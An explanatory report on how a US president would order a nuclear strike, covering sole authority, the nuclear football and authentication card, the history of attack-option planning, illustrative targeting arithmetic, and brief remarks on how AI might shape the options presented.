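# The nuclear football and pre-planned attack options: how a US president would decide on a nuclear strike, and what AI could change

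## Who can order a US nuclear strike

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, a power specialists call sole authority. It covers all of the nearly four thousand weapons in the US stockpile and applies whether or not an enemy has attacked first. According to Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons*, a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, the law does not require the president to consult anyone, and the president could give the order even if every adviser objected.

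The president could choose from attack options that military planners wrote well before any crisis. A military aide stays close by with a summary of these options in a briefcase, the nuclear football. Other people would judge whether an attack was under way, and some analysts estimate that, in the worst case, the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb their reports and decide. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military headquarters that plans nuclear strikes, intends to use artificial intelligence in its work. Its former commander, General Anthony Cotton, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on nuclear command systems.

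The government keeps much of this secret. Outsiders learn about it from official reports, declassified papers and the recollections of former officials. The recollections are the hardest to check.

### How the president came to hold the power

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were ordered under a much looser arrangement. In April 1945 Harry Truman, who had just become president, read a memorandum by General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project to build the bomb. Groves assumed that the United States would use the bomb against Japan. The directive sent to the air force commander on 25 July listed four cities, set the first attack for the first clear weather after about 3 August, and told him to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. It cited the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, but not Truman's. Truman insisted in his memoirs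 that he had made the final decision, but Knight-Boyle reads the documents as showing that Truman approved the bombing in broad terms and others ordered it.

That changed the day after Nagasaki. On 10 August Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote back by hand that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender early that morning, and Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, his commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Knight-Boyle treats Marshall's note, an order to stop, as the first use of the authority that presidents hold today.

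The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then transferred responsibility for making and keeping the bomb from the army to a civilian commission of five presidential appointees. The president could direct the commission to hand weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary". The Act let him define the purpose of any weapons he transferred but did not require his approval for each use, so Truman somewhat overstated the law when he later announced that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb". In practice, he kept control through civilian custody, because bombs had no locks yet and anyone who possessed one could set it off. When Defense Secretary James Forrestal raised the question of military custody in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman replied that he did not propose to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop one.

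On 16 September 1948 the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign and defence officials, adopted the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30. These formally gave the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the "Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required".

Allies got no veto either. In 1950, Truman told reporters that the use of nuclear weapons in Korea was under "active consideration". The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, then flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation, but got only a statement that Truman wished to keep him informed. Dwight Eisenhower later agreed to procedures for joint decisions with Britain, and in 1962 the United States and Britain declared that they would consult NATO "if time permits", but the president remained free to act alone under both arrangements.

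Truman wanted sole authority to order a nuclear strike so that he could restrain his generals. The policy has stayed the same, but the usual argument for it today is almost the opposite: a president may have to answer a surprise attack within minutes, and one person can decide faster than several.

### The current guidance

The Pentagon's latest report to Congress on nuclear employment guidance affirmed that "the President remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". The guidance is a classified instruction in which the president tells the military what its strike plans must achieve. The law requires the Pentagon to give Congress a summary when the guidance changes, and the latest was released on 15 November 2024, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Releases Nuclear Employment Report* (2024). The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the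 Ugly* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration updated the guidance in 2024. The administration had completed the last formal Nuclear Posture Review, a broad statement of what the weapons are for, in 2022.

The Trump administration is revising the guidance but has not published a posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a formal one because he thought the public policy of Trump's first term was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). The Pentagon instead began a narrower "nuclear strategy review". In August Colby described a "relook at the employment guidance" that would cover the responsibilities of STRATCOM's commander and the authorities of the defense secretary. He said the Pentagon would not release the review to the public. The same day, Admiral Richard Correll,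 who now commands STRATCOM, spoke to reporters of "expanding options" for the president (both quoted in Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026).

The new options would probably involve tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields than the strategic weapons that could strike Russia or China from afar. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, explains that the review will feed into an update of the president's guidance, and that Congress must receive a summary 60 days before any changes take effect. Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, reported that Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 November urging him to drop the plans. No new guidance had become public by then, so the 2024 version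 is the latest known. Nothing officials have disclosed about the review would change who gives the order.

### What the power rests on

The Constitution does not mention nuclear weapons, and specialists differ on the source of the president's sole authority to order their use. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. Knight-Boyle describes it as largely a policy tradition, legally supported by that role. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* also cites statutory language from 1946, still in federal law, about delivering weapons to the military for such use as the president deems necessary.

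Congress also has a claim to a say in the decision, because the Constitution gives it the power to declare war. Executive-branch lawyers argue that a president may use force without congressional approval if the operation serves important national interests and is limited in nature, scope and duration. It would be hard to argue that a large nuclear strike meets that test. But the executive branch has at times also claimed that Congress cannot limit the president at all in some cases, including national self-defence, and responding to an incoming missile attack would be a very clear case of self-defence. The president's legal authority to order a strike when no such attack is under way is much less settled.

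Under US procedure, neither Congress nor the military has to agree to a president's order to use nuclear weapons, and neither can overrule it. The ordinary chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the military commands. The secretary or another official would generally verify that the order came from the president, but the order does not need that official's consent. In a 2021 memorandum to Congress, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the president's chief military adviser, placed himself in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but outside the "chain of command". Officers have a duty to disobey a plainly illegal order, but they have no general right to refuse a lawful one because they think it unwise.

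### The forces and the people who run them

The United States can deliver strategic nuclear weapons in three ways, and each gives the president a different amount of time. Intercontinental ballistic missiles are in fixed silos across the Midwest that an attacker could destroy, so an attack on them would pressure the president to launch early. Bombers can leave their bases during a crisis, before an attack arrives. Missile submarines at sea might well survive an attack on US territory, so a president who counted on them could wait.

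STRATCOM, headquartered near Omaha, Nebraska, writes the strike plans and commands these forces. The National Military Command Center (NMCC), in the Pentagon, runs the emergency conferences between the president and military leaders and sends out the launch order. The sensors, command posts, aircraft and communication links that connect the president to the weapons are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. By some estimates, NC3 consists of about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that maintaining and modernising them would cost $154 billion over the ten years from 2025. Since 2018, STRATCOM's commander has also been in charge of NC3 operations, so the organisation that plans the strikes also oversees the systems the president would use to learn of an attack and respond to it.

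### Who wakes whom

In 2017, Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee to distinguish between possible crises in which the military wakes up the president and those in which the president wakes up the military.

Cold War planners built the system for the first kind of case, in which sensors detect what looks like an attack and officers call the president. The missiles' flight time sets the deadline, which is around 30 minutes for a missile from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one from a submarine closer to the US coast. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision." Even critics of sole authority tend to accept that the president could not consult Congress in that time.

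In the second kind, the president raises the idea of using nuclear weapons when no attack is on its way. US policy permits this, since the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The Congressional Research Service sees no legal barrier to a first strike beyond the laws of armed conflict, which commanders might cite to try to change the president's order. Because no incoming missiles limit the time to decide, the need for speed does little to explain why one person should decide alone. Most of the public worry about an erratic president concerns this case.

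Feaver's division is a good one, though a regional war could blur it. Colby has said he fears a mass attack on the United States less than a local, conventional war that turns nuclear and escalates. If an enemy fired a single small nuclear weapon at a fleet or a base overseas, the military would wake the president, but the president might then have hours or days to decide how to respond.

### Planned in advance, but not authorised in advance

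The attack options in the football have been approved in advance as plans, but this approval is not an order to strike. Military planners choose the targets, weapons and timing, and lawyers work with them to keep each option within the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians as such and harm out of proportion to the military gain. General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that a process involving the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs then approves the options and briefs them to the president.

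This preparation puts an option on the menu, but however ready the forces are, nobody may carry it out until the president orders it. Some Cold War presidents separately gave commanders permission to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies without a fresh order, a practice called pre-delegation. Lawyers can check a target and a warhead years ahead, but they cannot fully settle whether a strike would be necessary and proportionate, because that depends partly on what has happened by the day of the decision.

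### Formal authority and practical influence

Only the president has the formal authority to order a US nuclear strike. Many other people have practical influence over what the president sees, considers and chooses, including the officers who assess a warning, the planners who write the options, and the adviser who speaks first on the call with the president.

Truman could have stopped the 1945 atomic bombings, and on 10 August he halted further ones. Until then, other people had set up the decision so that the bombings would go ahead unless he intervened. Groves later described the president's part as "one of noninterference", a decision "not to upset the existing plans".

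Later presidents were less passive. In *A Sobering Duty*, a study of each president's experience with nuclear command for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kos found that most were horrified by the plans they inherited, especially those for total nuclear war. They consulted their advisers but did not always follow their advice. Influence on a president therefore has limits, though a president has far more room to reject a plan in a peacetime briefing than when missiles are already in flight.

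In the current review, Colby wants to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). He criticizes the large strategic options partly because he thinks political leaders would probably refuse to use them, so he is designing options with what a president might accept in mind. Markey and Merkley object that leaders may see smaller weapons as more "usable", which would make nuclear war more likely. Correll answers that a wider range of options would make an enemy less willing to use nuclear weapons in the first place. They disagree about the effect on war, but all of them assume that the list of options affects what leaders do. Software that sorted warning data or drafted those options could also influence leaders' decisions, without any power to order a launch.

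## What the football contains

The football, officially called the Presidential Emergency Satchel, is a briefcase with an aluminium frame and a black leather cover. It weighs about 45 pounds. It holds papers that a president away from the White House would need to choose a nuclear strike, and possibly some equipment for reaching the Pentagon, but it has no button for launching missiles.

The government has not published a list of the football's contents. The best-known inventory comes from *Breaking Cover*, the 1980 memoir of Bill Gulley, a former director of the White House Military Office, which the Nuclear Museum quotes. Gulley listed a "Black Book" of retaliatory options, a book of secret sites where the president could shelter, a few stapled pages on the emergency broadcast system, and a card with authentication codes. His list is probably incomplete, because it omits the draft proclamations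 that White House staff described in 1979 memos as being in the case. William Burr, a historian who has studied nuclear planning for three decades, told the Associated Press in 2023 that the contents "remain as inscrutable as they were 50 years ago" (published in Newsday).

### Emergency proclamations

The earliest papers in the football were mostly about governing the country after an attack. Burr (2025), in *Presidents and the ‘Nuclear Football’*, credits the idea of a satchel to Edward Beach, a military aide to Eisenhower, and cites photographs to show that naval aides were carrying one by 1957. In 1956, the administration had asked federal agencies to draft orders that a president could sign in a crisis to declare a national emergency, set up a censorship office and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. The agencies had nearly finished a set by June 1958.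 The satchel also held documents authorising the emergency use of nuclear weapons, including instructions for releasing some of them to NATO allies.

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower and his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, showed Kennedy the football's contents. Goodpaster's memorandum of the meeting is the only detailed record of such a briefing that Burr had found when he compiled the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018), a collection of declassified papers. The memorandum lists a book of emergency documents ready for signature, a text calling Congress into special session, and a document on authorising nuclear weapons. Goodpaster also showed Kennedy a book on the Defense Department's emergency actions and another on the advance authorisations Eisenhower had given to commanders.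 To demonstrate the system, Eisenhower pushed a button and said "Send a chopper". By his own account, a helicopter landed outside the Oval Office six minutes later.

The evidence that the proclamations stayed in the case is good up to the late 1970s. In *Meeting with the Vice President and Hugh Carter on the PEADs*, William Odom (1979) of the National Security Council staff told the national security adviser that they "are carried in the FOOTBALL". He explained that by signing them the president would assume emergency powers and start mobilising the economy for war.

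By then some officials thought the documents were of "doubtful legality" or "even illegal", according to the National Security Archive's *The Presidential “Football” From Eisenhower to George W. Bush* (2023), perhaps because they provided for martial law and mass arrests. Clift's *Update of Presidential Emergency Action Documents (PEADs)* (1979) warned Vice President Walter Mondale that Hugh Carter, the head of the president's official household, feared the entire series was obsolete because a nuclear attack would leave too little government to carry out the orders. Officials had revised the papers by the early 1980s but have not disclosed how. Burr, a historian, has "no doubt" that the football still includes the documents, but this is an informed inference, since its current contents are secret.

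### Emergency procedures

In January 1962, with a crisis over Berlin on President Kennedy's mind, his naval aide, Captain Tazewell Shepard, drew up questions for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Could the president order a strike in an emergency without first consulting the chiefs or the defense secretary? What would he say when he called the Pentagon's war room? How would the person who answered know that the caller was the president? Burr reads the questions as a sign that Kennedy wanted to be able to start the process himself, rather than only approve or reject a request from the military.

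No record of the meeting has surfaced. Afterwards McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote that Kennedy expected to be able to call the defense secretary and the chiefs into an emergency conference himself, as well as join one that they had called. Bundy also warned the Pentagon that Shepard would call random drills so that the war room's staff could practice handling such a request.

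In November 1962 the Pentagon sent the White House an "Emergency Actions Folder", which it later renamed the Gold Book. The folder apparently set out what the forces would do at each alert level, and Burr thinks it may also have contained the calling procedures Kennedy wanted. Some later accounts confuse the folder with the book of strike options. General Chester Clifton, a military aide to Kennedy and then to Lyndon Johnson, reported that the chiefs saw the Gold Book as "really a military command procedure", for use once political leaders had made their decisions. Declassified memos show that the folder existed and roughly what it was for, but they don't give its wording. The procedures in the case today remain highly classified.

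### The black book

The black book summarises the strikes a president could order. It began as the *SIOP Execution Handbook*, which General Maxwell Taylor, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave to Kennedy in July 1963. The SIOP, or Single Integrated Operational Plan, was the US nuclear war plan. Kennedy's administration had recently divided it from one enormous attack into several options. The handbook summarised these options and outlined the main decisions needed to carry them out.

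The handbook's "Consequences" section would estimate each side's deaths, industrial damage and remaining nuclear forces. While staff were drafting it, a war game produced a better result for the United States and its allies, and Taylor thought the section should take that into account. He may just have wanted current figures, but a president reading those pages in a crisis would have seen the results of a model that military staff had chosen and adjusted, and would have had little chance to question it.

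The 1964 edition had a reorganised section on decisions, which listed the recommendations the chiefs would make to the president, the decisions the president would have to make, and the orders the chiefs would then issue.

General Godfrey McHugh, an aide to Kennedy, told the writer William Manchester that the booklets used "cartoons and color schemes to make the thing more understandable". Manchester wrote in 1967 that the pages "looked like comic books" and were designed so that an aide could quickly tell the president how many people would die under Retaliation Able, Baker or Charlie. The declassified memos and these interviews support each other, so the black book of the 1960s is the best documented item in the football.

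Presidents did not study it much. Johnson listened closely to a briefing on the war plan in 1964, especially to the casualty figures, but he turned down the chiefs' repeated invitations to rehearse a decision. Jimmy Carter was the first president to agree to do so. Gulley recalled that most presidents seldom asked about changes to the contents, and he mocked the idea of the football as an "Answer Box," saying that it "raises as many questions as it answers."

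The black book that Gulley described had 75 loose-leaf pages printed in black and red. Carter, who had trained as a nuclear submarine officer, knew that he might have only a few minutes to use it. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the “Football” That Follows the President Everywhere*, he found the material too dense and ordered it drastically simplified. Colonel Buzz Patterson, who carried the football for Bill Clinton, later compared the shorter version to a "Denny's breakfast menu" and said, "It's like picking one out of Column A and two out of Column B." *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) mentions a single page that shows the major options graphically.

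A president can read one page in the time available, but could hardly read 75 pages. Somebody has to decide what to leave out, though, and a president under pressure is unlikely to ask for an option that is not on the page. The evidence for the modern book is thinner than for Kennedy's. It consists of recollections and expert accounts, and Burr knew of no substantive declassified record of how Carter or his successors were briefed on the football. The Pentagon may now call the book the "Nuclear Decision Handbook". That title appears in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (2022), but so much of the released text is redacted that the link to the book is a guess.

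### Is there a phone in it?

Manchester's sources told him that Kennedy's football included telephone numbers for the British prime minister and the French president, whom US presidents had agreed to consult if they could. Accounts differ, even within *Arms Control Today*, on whether today's football also holds communications equipment. Burr wrote there in March 2025 that it "reportedly" includes such equipment, with protection against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion and a tablet linked by satellite to warning systems. His sources were a 2013 article and a journalist's social media posts. A photo caption in Blair's 2018 article in the same magazine describes the contents as war plans and options, "not communications gear".

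The caption accompanies a picture of a retired satchel in a museum, so it doesn't establish what a current one holds. Some photographs of working footballs support Burr's account, because they show what looks like a small antenna sticking out of the bag. Clinton also told Boris Yeltsin in 1997, "All we carry, of course, are the codes and the secure phone," according to a transcript published by the Arms Control Association. He was speaking loosely at dinner, and the phone might have travelled outside the case. The football probably contains some means of communication, but the evidence for the tablet is weak.

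A president would not depend on that equipment alone. Blair explains that the president could join an emergency conference from the bunker under the White House, a vehicle or an aircraft, although the secure links are much less reliable on the move.

### The biscuit and the "launch codes"

The biscuit is a laminated card printed with codes that prove the president's identity. Gulley listed an authentication card among the football's contents, but presidents have carried it themselves since at least Carter's time. After the president chose an option, an officer in the Pentagon's command centre would issue a challenge, and the president would answer with the matching code from the card. Blair estimates that this would take a few seconds.

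The president would use the card to prove their identity to staff in the Pentagon's war room, who would then send launch crews two other codes in the launch order. One unlocks the weapons, and the other must match a sealed code in the crew's safe to show that the order is genuine. Blair writes that only the war room and alternate command centres, such as STRATCOM's, hold these two codes, so the common claim that the president "has the launch codes" is wrong.

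The belief that the football holds launch codes is an old mistake. Manchester wrote that Kennedy's satchel contained them, but Burr thinks it more likely held authentication material. A caption printed with Burr's own 2025 article still lists "launch codes" among the contents. George McNally, a former head of the White House communications office, gave a better description in 1965 when he told reporters to imagine a dollar bill torn in two, with one half at the Pentagon and the other with the president.

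Because of this arrangement, neither a president nor a thief who steals the card can fire a missile alone. The officers who hold the other codes still have no authority to reject a valid order.

### Lost cards and a close call

Presidents have misplaced the biscuit several times. Carter reportedly left his in a suit that went to the dry cleaner. Without it, he might have struggled to prove who he was in an emergency. Anyone who found it could have tried to impersonate him, but would not have had the codes that unlock the weapons.

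When a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in March 1981, the president's motorcade rushed to the hospital and left the aide with the football behind at the Washington Hilton. Reagan was also separated from the card when hospital staff removed his clothes before surgery. It turned up later, in a shoe according to Burr and in a plastic bag according to Smithsonian Magazine. Reagan could not have used the card under anaesthetic, so the more urgent problem was who could lawfully decide in his place. Carter had given Mondale a football for this sort of emergency, and later administrations continued the practice.

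Clinton's lapse lasted much longer. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs at the time, wrote in his autobiography that the president mislaid his card for several months in 2000, and called it "a gargantuan deal". Patterson dates a loss to the Monica Lewinsky scandal, which broke in 1998, so either Clinton lost the card twice or one of the two men misremembered. Shelton had good reason to be alarmed, because a president searching for his card during a surprise attack could have used up much of the time left to decide. The lapse did not obviously make an unauthorised launch more likely.

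On 6 January 2021, rioters who had broken into the Capitol came within about 100 feet of the vice president's football, which a Coast Guard officer was carrying down a staircase behind Mike Pence as they fled. If the rioters had seized the case, they could have exposed some of the government's most sensitive war plans, but they could not have launched any weapons. The vice president's football is a backup for the president's successor, and Donald Trump still held the authority to order a strike.

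In July 2021 the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Notification Procedures for the Presidential Emergency Satchel* announced a review of how officials would learn that a satchel had been lost, stolen or compromised. The inspector general concluded in 2022 that the Joint Staff had sufficient procedures for reporting such an incident, and that nobody could use compromised materials of this kind to launch nuclear weapons. The finding about launches fits Blair's account of the codes, but the reasoning behind it is redacted. The finding about procedures is harder to reconcile with later reports that military officials did not know on the day how close the rioters had come.

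### Yeltsin's offer

Russian presidents have their own briefcase, the *chemodanchik*, and Yeltsin disliked it. At the White House on 27 September 1994, he proposed to Clinton that they both get "rid of the nuclear footballs". He argued that communications had improved so much that nobody needed to "drag around one of these briefcases". Vice President Al Gore replied that the spread of nuclear weapons was creating new dangers. Clinton valued the football as a symbol, a "double check" that only an elected civilian could make the decision. The Americans agreed only that the idea needed study.

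Yeltsin raised it again over a private dinner in Helsinki, which the White House's *Private Dinner with Russian President Yeltsin* (1997) dates to 21 March 1997. He had recently had surgery and temporarily passed control of Russia's nuclear weapons to his prime minister. He complained to Clinton that "you and I are the only leaders who have to do this". He seems to have thought that ordinary means of keeping in touch would be enough, and nothing in the published exchange suggests that he wanted to automate the decision. Clinton said he would have to think about it and turned to Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state. Talbott answered that, given their responsibilities, it made more sense for the two presidents to keep the devices with them at all times than to have the function "assigned to a computer somewhere or to anyone else".

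## How attack options are planned before a crisis

The page of options that a president might read in a crisis summarises years of work by the White House, the Pentagon and STRATCOM. The Pentagon outlines that work in the *Nuclear Matters Handbook* (2020), but warns that the book is "neither authoritative nor directive". Knight-Boyle added detail by interviewing General Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the Joint Staff. The real options are secret, but Weaver gave a strike on Russia's missile silos as a plausible example.

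### From the president's guidance to a list of targets

A new president can keep the previous president's guidance or replace it. Only the White House can formally start a revision, though others can propose one. Weaver recalled that after the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the defense secretary recommended new guidance to the national security adviser because the review differed from the previous one. National Security Council staff then usually convene a working group from the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the State Department and the Energy Department to draft the new guidance.

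The guidance sets aims and leaves others to choose the targets. A strike on silos would serve the aim of damage limitation, which means destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can hit the United States. NBC News reported in August that the current Pentagon review would give this aim less weight, according to Liang. If the president agreed, planners would have less reason to keep a large option for striking silos, or could assign fewer weapons to it.

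The defense secretary turns the president's aims into more specific instructions, in a document that ranks the plans by priority and states what forces planners can count on. For decades the Pentagon called this document the Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, but it has since renamed it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs then issues more detailed instructions to the military commands. Two offices have therefore interpreted the president's aims before they reach STRATCOM's planners.

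STRATCOM and the regional commands propose and vet targets. For the silo option, they would need the location of each silo and an estimate of how much blast it could withstand. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes that estimate with engineering models and stores the result in a database as a "vulnerability number".

*Nuclear Targeting Terms for Engineers and Scientists* (St Ledger, 2017), a primer from Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains how these numbers work. One sample rating means a target has an even chance of suffering the specified damage when the blast raises air pressure by 10 pounds per square inch. The chance rises gradually with pressure, following a curve analysts fitted to the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Silos are far harder to destroy. The primer's hypothetical silo fails somewhere between 10,000 and 15,000 pounds per square inch.

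### Matching weapons to targets

Planners next compare each weapon's explosive power and accuracy with the target's size, hardness and defences. They measure accuracy as the radius of the circle within which half of the weapons would land. Accuracy is especially important against a silo, because only a very close explosion produces enough pressure to destroy it.

Planners don't always aim at the centre of a target. St Ledger describes an airfield with a fuel depot, a command post and a weapons store, where one weapon aimed between the three might replace three weapons. Planners could also shift the aim point away from something they wanted to spare, such as the generators near an electricity distribution centre.

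To judge whether a weapon is good enough for its target, planners calculate its damage expectancy, the overall chance that it will do the required damage. They multiply four probabilities:

damage expectancy = survival before launch × reliability × penetration of defences × destruction of the target

Survival means the weapon escapes an enemy attack and can still launch. Reliability covers both the missile or aircraft and the warhead. Penetration is the chance of getting past the enemy's defences. The last term is the chance that a weapon does the required damage if it arrives and explodes. St Ledger gives the same formula but calls the third term the "probability of arrival", a phrase that planners also use for the product of the first three.

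Planners also have to specify the level of damage required, because a 70 percent chance of damage means little without it. "Severe" damage to a building means structural collapse, while "moderate" damage means the building is unusable until it has had major repairs.

In an example with illustrative numbers, one missile aimed at one silo has a 0.95 chance of surviving until launch and a 0.90 chance of working. Its chance of getting past defences is 1.0, because the silo has none, and its chance of destroying the silo is 0.85. The damage expectancy is 0.95 × 0.90 × 1.0 × 0.85, or about 0.73.

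That leaves the silo with a 27 percent chance of surviving. Suppose planners add a second weapon with the same odds, and the success of one has no effect on the other. The silo then survives only if both fail, which has a probability of about 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.07, so the damage expectancy of the pair is about 0.93.

### Why two weapons may not be independent

Two warheads that arrive at one silo at nearly the same time can interfere with each other. In St Ledger's simple model, the first explosion destroys any warhead that follows. Extra warheads then help only if the earlier ones fail to arrive or fail to explode, so they don't help if the first one explodes and the silo survives.

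With the illustrative numbers above, this makes a large difference:

| Weapons per silo | Damage expectancy if the weapons are independent | Damage expectancy if the first explosion destroys the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The total in the right-hand column can never exceed 0.85, the chance that a single explosion destroys the silo. A planner who needed 0.90 would have to space out the arrivals or find a more accurate or powerful weapon. But spacing out the arrivals gives Russia time to fire the missiles still in their silos.

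Several weapons can also fail for the same reason. A design fault might disable every warhead of one type, so planners sometimes assign two different kinds of weapon, such as a submarine missile and a bomb, to the same target. Mixing weapons would not help if intelligence analysts had underestimated the strength of a target silo, because both weapons might then be too weak to destroy it.

### How the damage requirement sets the number of weapons

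If there were a hundred such silos and each weapon succeeded or failed independently, a required damage expectancy of 70 percent would take 100 weapons, one for each silo. Raising it to 90 percent would take 200, 95 percent would take 300, and 99 percent would take 400. Each additional 100 weapons would add less destruction than the 100 before, so a small increase in the required percentage can justify a large part of an arsenal.

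Caution in estimating a target's strength has a similar effect. If analysts can say only that a silo fails between 10,000 and 15,000 pounds per square inch, a planner who wants to be sure of destroying it will assume 15,000. St Ledger calls this an "offensive conservative" estimate. It may lead planners to assign more or larger weapons than necessary.

A US missile's chance of surviving until launch depends on when planners expect the president to launch. St Ledger notes that it is lower if the US waits out an attack than if it launches before the enemy's warheads land. If survival in the example fell from 0.95 to 0.50, one weapon's damage expectancy would drop to 0.38, and planners would need five independent weapons per silo, instead of two, to pass 90 percent. A plan therefore looks much more effective on paper if it assumes the president will launch early.

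STRATCOM writes the attack options and also supplies most of the numbers used to judge them. It calculates the odds that weapons will survive and penetrate defences, provides the reliability figures for missiles and aircraft, and makes the final decision on accuracy figures. The Energy Department supplies the reliability figures for the warheads. STRATCOM's role makes sense because it knows the forces best, but the president would have no practical way to check the numbers during a crisis.

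Damage expectancy also leaves out the number of people who would die near the target. Planners and lawyers have to consider that separately.

### Timing, legal review and approval

Once planners have matched weapons to targets, they assign particular missiles, submarines or bombers. They account for how long each takes to get ready and reach its target, and which countries it would fly over. In the silo option, they would have to time the warheads closely enough to catch Russia's missiles on the ground without one explosion ruining the next warhead's attack.

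Lawyers take part throughout. For this option, the ban on attacking civilians as such is easier to satisfy than the requirement of proportionality. A missile silo is plainly a military target, but explosions near the ground can spread radioactive fallout over people who live far from any silo.

Planners can reduce civilian deaths by using a smaller or more accurate weapon, replacing one large weapon with several small ones, detonating a weapon higher in the air to limit fallout, or moving the aim point. Some of these changes also reduce the blast pressure on a missile silo, which makes destroying it less likely. A strict damage requirement can therefore conflict with protecting civilians. How lawyers have resolved this conflict in actual attack options is secret.

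The rules on targeting civilians have changed a great deal since the first joint war plan. In February 1960 the Joint Chiefs recommended four kinds of target, including population centres. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger described a general ban on targeting civilians "per se", which he said was meant mainly to make the plans "conform with Western morality" (quoted by Kos). The ban applied to what planners aimed at, so an attack on a factory or headquarters in a city could still kill much of the city's population.

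After the defense secretary and the chairman approve the silo option, a short version goes into the black book. STRATCOM's planners keep working on the full plan. Kehler told Knight-Boyle, "that machine is turning all the time". Weaver explained that if Russia dismantled some silos under an arms control agreement, planners would remove them from the option, and if Russia built new ones, they might add them. A president briefed on the option in January might therefore order a somewhat different strike by choosing it in December.

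### From one massive attack to a menu

Before 1960 each US military service had its own nuclear war plan, with massive destruction as the only option. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the air force's nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted to destroy Soviet nuclear forces. The navy feared this would lead to an ever longer target list and an arms race, and it preferred to strike a smaller number of government and industrial centres. The Joint Chiefs recommended targets of both kinds, and Eisenhower approved a single combined plan, the SIOP. He told an aide that a briefing on the targeting plans had frightened "the devil out of me".

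The first version, SIOP-62, named for fiscal year 1962, was close to a single massive attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that the conflict would become an all-out nuclear war after some initial conventional attacks, and Kennedy asked for more choices.

SIOP-63 gave the president some options by separating attacks on Soviet nuclear forces from attacks on other military targets and on cities and industry. In principle, he could order one and hold back the others. Kos found that few people took the smaller options seriously. SAC did not want limits on what it could do in a nuclear war, and an exception for "military necessity" gave its commander wide discretion.

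When Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, were briefed on the attack options, even the most limited one used 1,750 nuclear weapons. Nixon was "visibly horrified", according to Kos. Kissinger wanted threats that an enemy might believe a president would carry out, and asked how anyone could rationally decide to kill 80 million people.

In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, or NSDM-242, which told the military to prepare limited options. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger issued more detailed instructions in April. The planning system that grew out of this effort sorted attacks roughly by size:

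- Major attack options would hit a whole class of targets, such as an enemy's nuclear forces.
- Selected attack options would hit part of a class, such as the silos in one region.
- Limited options would use far fewer weapons, partly to show an enemy that the United States could do much more but was willing to stop.

Schlesinger also asked for regional options, which would use forces near a local war. Under this scheme, an attack on all of Russia's silos would be part of a major option, while an attack on one missile field might be a selected option.

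### How planners resisted

Presidential orders did not reliably change the plans. Kos reports that the SIOP released in 1976, two years after NSDM-242, still had no limited options. Jimmy Carter called for "flexible sub-options" in July 1980, but the more detailed guidance came out only as he was leaving office, and Ronald Reagan's administration soon replaced it.

Franklin Miller, who became the Pentagon's director of strategic forces policy in October 1981, saw that the targeting plans did not match what presidents had asked for. He could not properly examine the gap until 1985, when his office took over nuclear targeting policy. Before that, he recalled, a civilian's request for information had to go from an assistant secretary to the director of the Joint Staff and then to the targeting staff at Strategic Air Command headquarters in Nebraska. Months later, the civilians would be told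 they had "no need to know".

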